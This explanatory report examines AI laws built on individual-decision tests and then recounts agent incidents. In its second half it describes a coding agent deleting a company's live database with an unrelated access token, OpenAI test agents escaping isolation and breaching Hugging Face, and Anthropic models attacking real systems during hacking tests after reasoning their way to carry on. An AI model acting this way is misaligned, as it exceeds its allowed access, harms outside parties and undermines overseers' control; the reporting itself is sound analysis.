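# Harms from AI systems that never decide anything about an individual person

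## What an individual-decision test asks

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a system only when it makes or influences a decision about a particular person, such as whether she gets a loan, a job, a flat or a welfare benefit. This condition is an individual-decision test. European data-protection law has included one for years, and the test now limits the scope of a Colorado statute, a set of California regulations and much of the European Union's list of high-risk AI systems. AI systems can also do serious damage without deciding anything about an individual, and a law that relies on this test does not cover that damage.

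A bank might refuse someone a loan because a model gave her a low score based on her income, debts and payment history. A software company might use an AI agent to clear old files off its servers. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited human direction.) If the agent mistakes the live customer database for a stale copy and deletes it, the company could be offline for a week. The deletion would probably cost far more money than the loan refusal. But under an individual-decision test, the loan applicant gets a notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal, while the law doesn't cover the agent at all because it made no decision about an individual person.

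Every law needs a trigger, the fact that brings a system or event under it. A decision about a person is one possible trigger. A legislature could instead choose the amount of damage, the type of asset (a power grid, say) or the danger that a very capable model poses, which is roughly where California's SB 53 starts. If a harm doesn't meet the trigger, the rest of the law won't cover it, however carefully it is drafted.

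### Three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual*, an article on how European law should deal with AI, Smuha (2021) sorted harms by whose interest suffers. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and counted the breach of a right as a setback even where nobody suffers physically.

Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system that leads the police or another user to discriminate against a person of colour. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, such as all the people of colour who suffer discrimination because of the system, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm damages an interest that people share. Everyone, including people whose faces the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and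 Smuha argued that this interest is distinct from a person's own interest in not suffering discrimination.

She gave two more examples of societal harm. Political campaigns can profile voters and target them with manipulative messages, which damages the election for everyone, not only for the voters who received them. Officials with a backlog of welfare or tax cases may lean on an AI system's suggestions without being able to check them, which leaves nobody really accountable for whether the decisions are lawful.

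Someone might object that a societal interest is just a very large number of small individual ones. Perhaps so, as a matter of philosophy, but the distinction has practical teeth. With a collective harm, a lawyer can in principle build up the whole from its parts by adding claimant to claimant. That doesn't work for a corrupted election. A voter whose candidate won has as much of a stake in a fair vote as a voter whose candidate lost, and neither has a loss to put a figure on. Smuha's complaint about European law was that it relies mostly on individuals to bring challenges, and that they can usually do so only by showing a breach of their own rights or damage to their own interests. (Her proposed remedies come from environmental law.)

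Her scheme sorts harms by who bears them. An individual-decision test depends on a separate question, which is whether the AI system decided anything about those people.

### Colorado's four conditions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is among the purest examples of the test. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that day on. The law covers "automated decision-making technology", and under its nested definitions a system qualifies only if it meets four conditions at once. It helps to check the loan model and the database agent against each condition in turn.

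*The technology processes personal data.* It must also use computation to generate an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score. The loan model meets this condition, and the database agent may too. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) take their definition of processing from the state's privacy law, and that definition includes storing and deleting personal data. A customer database contains names and addresses. A model that controls the pumps at a waterworks would not meet this condition.

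The test requires that someone use the output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, judgment or determination about a person. A tool that only assists a human decision-maker still counts. A loan model meets this requirement because the bank uses its score to judge the applicant. An agent that deletes customer records does not, because its output is a command to a server and nobody uses that command to judge any of the customers.

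*The decision falls in a covered domain.* The law applies only to a "consequential decision", which in Colorado means a decision about a consumer's access to, or terms for, something in one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

"Consumer" here includes employees and job applicants. Refusals count, and so can bad terms if they are likely to materially limit a person's access. The draft rules give the example of a tenant who must pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a model rated her as likely to damage the property. Colorado does not cover decisions about individuals in other areas of life, such as a gym's use of a model to turn away membership applicants.

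For the third condition, the statutory definition covers a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer. If the database had belonged to a bank and its customers had lost access to their accounts for a week, they would probably have little success arguing that the deletion was an action relating to their access to a financial service. The action must be "about a consumer", and the agent did nothing about any customer in particular. Even if a court accepted the argument, the agent would still fail the second condition, because nobody used its output to decide anything about an individual.

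*The output materially influences the decision.* The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical and trivial uses don't count. Human involvement doesn't exempt a system from the law. In one of the draft rules' examples, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as the scores of the staff who interviewed the candidate. In another, an employee at an apartment building reviews the score that sets a security deposit. In both cases, the organization using the technology owes the person a disclosure.

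It is hard to prove that an output affected the outcome, because a loan officer who saw a low score and refused the loan can nearly always say that she would have refused it anyway. The legislature seems to have foreseen this difficulty, because it let the attorney general write presumptions and examples to clarify the term. These are now among the contested parts of the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked the department to narrow the presumption in its interim draft of 6 October to the statutory standard. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Wherever the department draws the line, the test still requires a decision about a consumer that an output could influence.

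When all four conditions hold, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") must tell consumers beforehand that the system is in use, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. She can then ask for corrections to wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for review by a person with authority to overturn the decision. The company that built the system (the "developer") must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Both must keep records for three years.

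### What Colorado leaves out

Many systems don't meet the four conditions. The Colorado General Assembly also wrote a long list of express exclusions, several of which cover systems that can do harm without judging anyone.

One exclusion covers activities related to technologies for cybersecurity and system reliability, as well as spam filtering and controls on money laundering. Its aim is presumably to spare a bank from having to explain its intrusion detection to the people it flags. But an agent that maintains servers is plausibly a system-reliability technology, so this exclusion could exempt the database agent even if it met every condition above.

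Another exclusion covers advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. The law excludes low-stakes and routine decisions only if they do not materially influence someone's access to a covered domain, but it puts no such condition on this exclusion. On that wording, a system that shows advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men would fall outside this law, although it affects who gets which job. Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes still apply to it. Recommendation, search and moderation systems also shape what a whole population reads, and the exclusion applies to them in that role too.

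The exclusion for internal use removes a developer's duties but not a deployer's. The law does not count a company as a developer if it builds a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions. The company then does not have to write documentation for deployers, which makes sense because it has no outside deployers. But an employer that builds its own hiring model and uses it on Colorado applicants still owes them notices and a human review.

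AI companies need no exclusion for most internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A model that writes code, runs experiments or manages computing jobs makes no decision about a consumer, so it does not meet the test's second condition, however much authority the company has given it.

The law does not cover a system that answers questions or generates content in natural language, such as a general-purpose chatbot, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using it for them. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the law also does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy statute HIPAA, except when they act as employers.

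### The law it replaced, and the lawsuit

SB 26-189 replaced a stricter statute that never took effect. Colorado enacted that statute, SB 24-205, in May 2024 as the first comprehensive state law on AI. It too applied to systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions, in nearly the same domains. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, written by Levi and Ghaemmaghami for the law firm Skadden, explains that the older law gave companies a duty of care to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and required a risk-management programme and annual impact assessments. The new law drops all three. It also drops notices to the attorney general about high-risk systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Since the trigger was nearly the same, even the stricter law would not have covered the database agent.

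Part of the pressure to repeal Colorado's SB 24-205 came from a lawsuit. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company alleged that the law violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection, in part by forcing developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April.

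Three days later, the court approved an agreement that limits enforcement of both the old law and the new one. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not open an investigation or bring an action over violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement from the same legislative session, that occur before the fourteenth day after the court rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that motion within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the law.

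Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new statute and got a deadline of 11 June. Nothing was filed that day, and as of 16 November the only docket entry after April was a lawyer's withdrawal. The more natural reading is that the 28 days start when the attorney general adopts his final rules. He held a public hearing on them on 26 October and must adopt them by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

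The law will take effect on 1 January, but the only official with power to enforce it cannot do so yet. Since the order goes by the date of the violation, it seems he also could not act later against a company that ignores the law in January. It is also unclear how much of xAI's case remains, because much of the complaint attacked the discrimination duties, which no longer exist, and the order allows for an amended complaint.

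### Versions in Europe and California

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known law similar to Colorado's. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It is broader than Colorado's law because it is not limited to listed domains, but narrower because the word "solely" often excludes systems that only advise a human decision-maker. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or the needs of a contract.

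The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. Member states resisted the plan. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, had opposed the changes to the article's structure. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that those changes appeared to be gone from a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate. Either version of the article would still apply only where there is a decision about a person.

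California's regulations on automated decision-making take effect on the same day as Colorado's statute. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply only to businesses already covered by the state's privacy act, which in practice means those with revenue above roughly $28 million, those that handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing such information. Colorado's statute has no size threshold. California also requires that the technology "substantially replace" human decision-making. The technology does not meet that condition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules cover fewer domains than Colorado's statute, leaving out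 insurance and public benefits. Where they do apply, they give consumers more than Colorado's statute does. With some exceptions, a business must let consumers opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

Article 22 and California's rules both apply only when a machine decides something about a person without human involvement. AI agents work with very little supervision, but that alone doesn't bring them under either set of rules. The database agent acted entirely alone, and it falls outside both because it decided nothing about anyone.

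The EU's AI Act is different because its strictest ordinary duties can apply to a system that makes no decisions about individuals. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is through the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most of these centre on individuals, such as recruitment, the evaluation of employees, and access to education and essential services. But itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams, notes in its summary that the annex also covers critical infrastructure. This includes AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, the supply of water or electricity. The second route is through product-safety law, which covers AI inside regulated products, where the concern is again that a malfunction will injure someone.

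An agent that manages safety controls on a power grid could be a high-risk system in Europe but fall outside Colorado's law. An agent that tidies a software company's servers would probably not be high-risk in Europe or covered by Colorado's law.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the uses listed in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

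### The case for the test

Legislatures had good reason to use the individual-decision test. It works rather well for the harms it was meant to address, and many of the procedures in these laws would be hard to carry out without it.

Discrimination is the obvious case for an individual-decision test. A person suffers discrimination when someone treats her worse than others in getting a job, a home or a loan, so a law covering those decisions applies where the harm happens. The test also identifies somebody with a reason to complain. An applicant who is refused a loan knows it and has an incentive to find out why, and regulators don't have to look for her.

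The remedies also depend on there being a decision about a particular person. In the draft Colorado rules' example of the tenant with the doubled deposit, the landlord's system gave her a risk score of 82 out of 100, and the landlord must tell her the score and that it came from her rental history and credit score. If the rental history belongs to someone else with the same name, she is probably the person best placed to notice. She can correct the data because they are about her, and a human reviewer can reconsider the outcome because it is a single outcome with its own file. When the harm is a deleted database, it is hard to see who the company would send an explanation to or what a reviewer would reconsider.

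The test also makes the law less burdensome. A company can usually tell in advance whether it is using a system for decisions such as hiring people or setting their rents, and if it isn't, the law doesn't apply. A law that covered any AI system capable of causing harm would cover nearly everything, including spell-checkers, which Colorado's legislators excluded by name.

The actual statute preserves these advantages somewhat unevenly. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the Colorado rules, argued in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because a person must also be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. The statute helps only partly with this. It gives no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the tenant can correct her rental history but cannot dispute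 the score of 82 itself.

She cannot sue under the law either, because it creates no private right of action. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami. The legislature gave his department $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for this work in the first year. Until 2030, he must give a company sixty days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Victims of discrimination can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes, and SB 26-189 divides fault between the developer and the deployer in those cases.

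Discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many decisions, but an applicant sees only her own. She may get a letter that accurately attributes her refusal to length of employment and still not learn that the model refuses women twice as often as men. The annual impact assessments in SB 24-205 might have revealed that pattern. Colorado dropped the assessments, which covered outcomes across people, and kept a trigger based on decisions about individuals.

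Smuha identified three reasons why individuals often fail to act even where they have rights, and these make a fair checklist for laws of this kind. People may not know that a system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem), which Colorado's notices directly address. They may know but find the harm too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem), though a request for human review is at least much cheaper than a lawsuit. Finally, they may have consented to the practice in exchange for some personal benefit, weakening the position of everyone else it affects (the egocentrism problem). Notices and reviews don't address this last problem, and Article 22 has an exception for explicit consent.

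### Is the decision about a person, or is a person hurt?

Whether an AI system makes a decision about a person is a separate question from whether anyone gets hurt, and all four combinations of answers occur. A system that makes no decisions about people can therefore still hurt them, and the fact that nobody in particular was hurt doesn't show that no decision was made about anybody.

| | A particular person is hurt | No particular person is hurt |
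|---|---|---|
| **The system helps decide something about a person** | A bank's model refuses a woman a loan because it has someone else's debts on her file. | The same model approves a loan for an applicant who can afford it, on ordinary terms. |
| **The system decides nothing about any person** | An agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, and a patient misses a treatment. | Automated accounts flood an election campaign with false reports, and the electorate as a whole is worse informed. |

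Colorado's law covers AI systems used to make decisions about individuals, even when the decision harms no one. A bank must tell a loan applicant that it uses an AI model whether or not she gets the loan, and only the duties that follow an adverse outcome depend on the result. The law doesn't cover systems that make no decisions about individuals, however much damage they cause.

Systems in the top row can also cause societal harm. Smuha's overworked welfare officials make decisions about named people, and a Colorado agency that did the same would owe a notice to each person it decided against. But if the agency's system misapplies the benefit rules, the damage to the rule of law also affects people who never applied for benefits. A law with an individual-decision test covers that system but offers remedies only to the applicants.

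The clinic's patient is perhaps the most instructive case, because she is an identifiable person harmed without any decision about her. She can say what happened to her and when, and she may well be able to sue the clinic for negligence. Legislators have begun to deal with some harms in her cell by choosing other triggers. Colorado passed HB 26-1263 in the same year as SB 26-189. It requires chatbot operators to have protocols for users who show signs of suicide or self-harm, and it applies because someone is talking to a chatbot. The EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, which gravely harm the person shown even though the system makes no decision about her. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

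Whether the agent that deletes a database belongs in the bottom row depends on what the database held, even if the command is the same. If it held a clinic's appointments, a patient can identify the treatment she missed. If it held a software company's test results, the loss falls on the company and then, in amounts too small for anyone to notice, on its shareholders, staff and customers.

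## Agents that damage computer systems and infrastructure

AI agents have already deleted live databases, much like the agent in the earlier example. These accidents tend to follow the same course. Someone gives an agent a task and access rights, often more than the task needs. The agent runs into an obstacle and changes something outside its task in a way that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a disk. The damage then reaches people who have never heard of the agent, because their systems depend on the one it changed.

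A human administrator with too many permissions can cause the same accident, and many have. Agents differ mainly in how fast they act and how persistently they look for a way around an obstacle. An engineer whose password doesn't work will usually ask a colleague, whereas an agent may search the disk for another password.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

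The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and a single command deleted them in nine seconds.

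The most recent backup Crane could access was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newer firms were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

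PocketOS eventually got its data back. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that it had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data. The recovery took 30 minutes once the two chief executives were in touch, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disruption and the cleanup that followed. Reports that PocketOS lost three months of data describe the situation on the Saturday, before the recovery.

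Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but its process for creating tokens didn't make clear which kind to pick and made the broadest the easiest to create. Both sides agree that Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, but that the interface used by software had no delay. Railway has since added one. The delay would have prevented nearly all of the harm, even with the same model.

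Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation based on the log in front of it, whether or not that explanation is correct. The command itself is better evidence, and Railway's account of it matches Crane's.

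Some reports also mixed up the companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib described Cursor as Railway's editor. Anthropic made the model, Railway hosted the data, and Cursor is a separate business.

The people at the rental counters were identifiable, like the clinic's patient in the earlier example. But the agent made no decision about them, so a test limited to decisions about individuals would not cover the deletion.

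### A disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, went down. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder reports that the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, and that employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool.

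Amazon rejected the story. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to view their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption.

These accounts are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. An agent can delete an environment only if someone has given it permission, so "user error" and "the agent did it" can describe the same event. The two sides still dispute whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment, and neither has published anything that would settle it.

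Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Companies that sell both cloud services and coding agents have an interest in how such incidents are labelled. So do companies that sell protection against agents, whose incident counts are best treated as leads to follow up.

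### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The PocketOS agent damaged its own user's system. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but the agents left the isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

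According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical report, the agents

- ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one machine
- downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data
- read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

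According to OpenAI, the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Altering them would have been much worse than stealing some code, because many developers build on those files without checking them.

Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

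OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service, according to OpenAI's technical report. The outage inconvenienced nobody outside the company, but it is one of the few that a company has openly attributed to its agents. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began on 8 July.

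### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The search missed one set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

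Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity, according to Anthropic's later assessment. The size of the search is somewhat reassuring, but the review relied on a Claude model, and the first search had missed an incident.

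All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

| Model | What it affected | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (January 2026) | Systems of outside parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task; Anthropic has yet to study this case in depth |
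| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company, including a database with several hundred rows of live data; it also deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, and one security company's live database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Eventually stopped |

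The 15 systems probably belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, and the package registry removed the malicious package within about an hour. Ordinary developers do not seem to have been affected, though the model did nothing to limit the harm.

The affected organisations did not report the incidents, and the two that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress complained that an April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic found the January incident later, after it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

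These four incidents do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. In that incident too, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios noted that Meta has also said one of its own models hacked real systems during testing.

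### Did the models know the targets were real?

Anthropic's July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. On this view, the remedy is mostly better isolation and clearer prompts.

Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that account. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. The first kind is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

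The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the output of each step in the incident, without any context, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently tell real systems from simulated ones, so the problem was how it interpreted the evidence once it was committed to a plan.

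The researchers also replayed the incident from points shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, changing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to say so but did not significantly change what it did. An explicit statement that a live host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of its own work had followed. This last result is also relevant to ordinary accidents. PocketOS too had written rules against destructive actions, and a rule given at the start of a long session may have little effect by the end.

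The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. But it continued attacking in most of the replays, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

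In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better, but were still willing roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The 30% could therefore mean that the models would take such actions in nearly a third of runs on the real internet, or that they recognise a test and would behave better outside one.

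Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinating with other agents or hiding what it had done. It also considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. METR is investigating independently.

### Power, water, telecoms and cloud services

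No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a large outage of electricity, water, telecommunications or cloud services. The AWS incident comes closest, but even by the Financial Times' account it interrupted only a tool for viewing bills.

A run of failures in November 2026 made many people suspect AI. Within about a week, the US aviation regulator stopped flights nationwide for longer than at any time since September 2001, Microsoft's email service failed, and JPMorgan Chase customers struggled to reach their accounts. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed "the SI", meaning superintelligence, in a television interview.

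*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the organisations' own explanations, which were more mundane. Chase blamed an internal software bug. The aviation regulator said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment, and Microsoft cited a months-old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. United Airlines, which also delayed flights, cited only "a technology problem". None of the organisations named an AI agent. Users filed nearly six million problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five.

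AI may still have contributed indirectly. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that banking and National Security Agency sources told Congress hurried software updates had caused the outages. AI models had been finding security flaws quickly, and organisations were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. If the report is right, people broke these systems while trying to protect them from AI, so the headline is stronger than this evidence supports.

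The November failures do show how damage spreads. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker interviewed, compared it to a broken traffic light that backs up cars, sends drivers into the side streets, and soon leaves the whole district stuck. At Microsoft, overloaded servers kept failing as they tried to recover. An agent's mistake in a system like that could do far more damage than the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which affected only one company's customers.

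People remain the proven threat to power grids. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts the alarm over agents that September with two acts of physical sabotage against Germany's electricity supply in the same period. But the lack of an agent-caused blackout is weak evidence about the future, because it may reflect how little control grid operators have given agents so far. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also show that capable models can reach systems nobody meant them to touch.

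### What infrastructure law covers

Infrastructure laws can apply even when a system made no decision about a person, but most of the incidents above don't meet the conditions that trigger them.

The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. On its own, the second half of that definition could cover almost any agent that controls a power station.

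The Act's explanatory recitals narrow the definition of these components to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Their examples are a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. Components used solely for cybersecurity don't count. On this reading, an AI system that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure is high-risk, while one that controls which pumps run may not be, because the network can't operate without it. A coding agent with access to a cloud provider's servers fits the definition even less.

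The Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for the systems it covers, once the postponed rules apply in December 2027. It also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the high-risk uses it lists. It expressly excludes critical infrastructure from that right, evidently because a system such as a water-pressure monitor doesn't make decisions about individuals.

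The Act separately defines a "serious incident", which the provider of a high-risk system must report to the authorities. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
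- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The disruption must be irreversible to count. A one-day power outage in a city is a serious disruption but arguably not an irreversible one, in which case the provider would have to report it only if someone was hurt or property was seriously harmed. The PocketOS deletion would not meet this part of the definition, because car rental is not critical infrastructure and the data was recovered.

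Montana has one of the few US state laws aimed at AI in infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the Act also requires the organisation deploying it to develop a risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the federal government's AI risk framework. The duty arises after the system is in use, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it. The Act would not cover an agent that gets into a facility from outside, because nobody there has deployed it.

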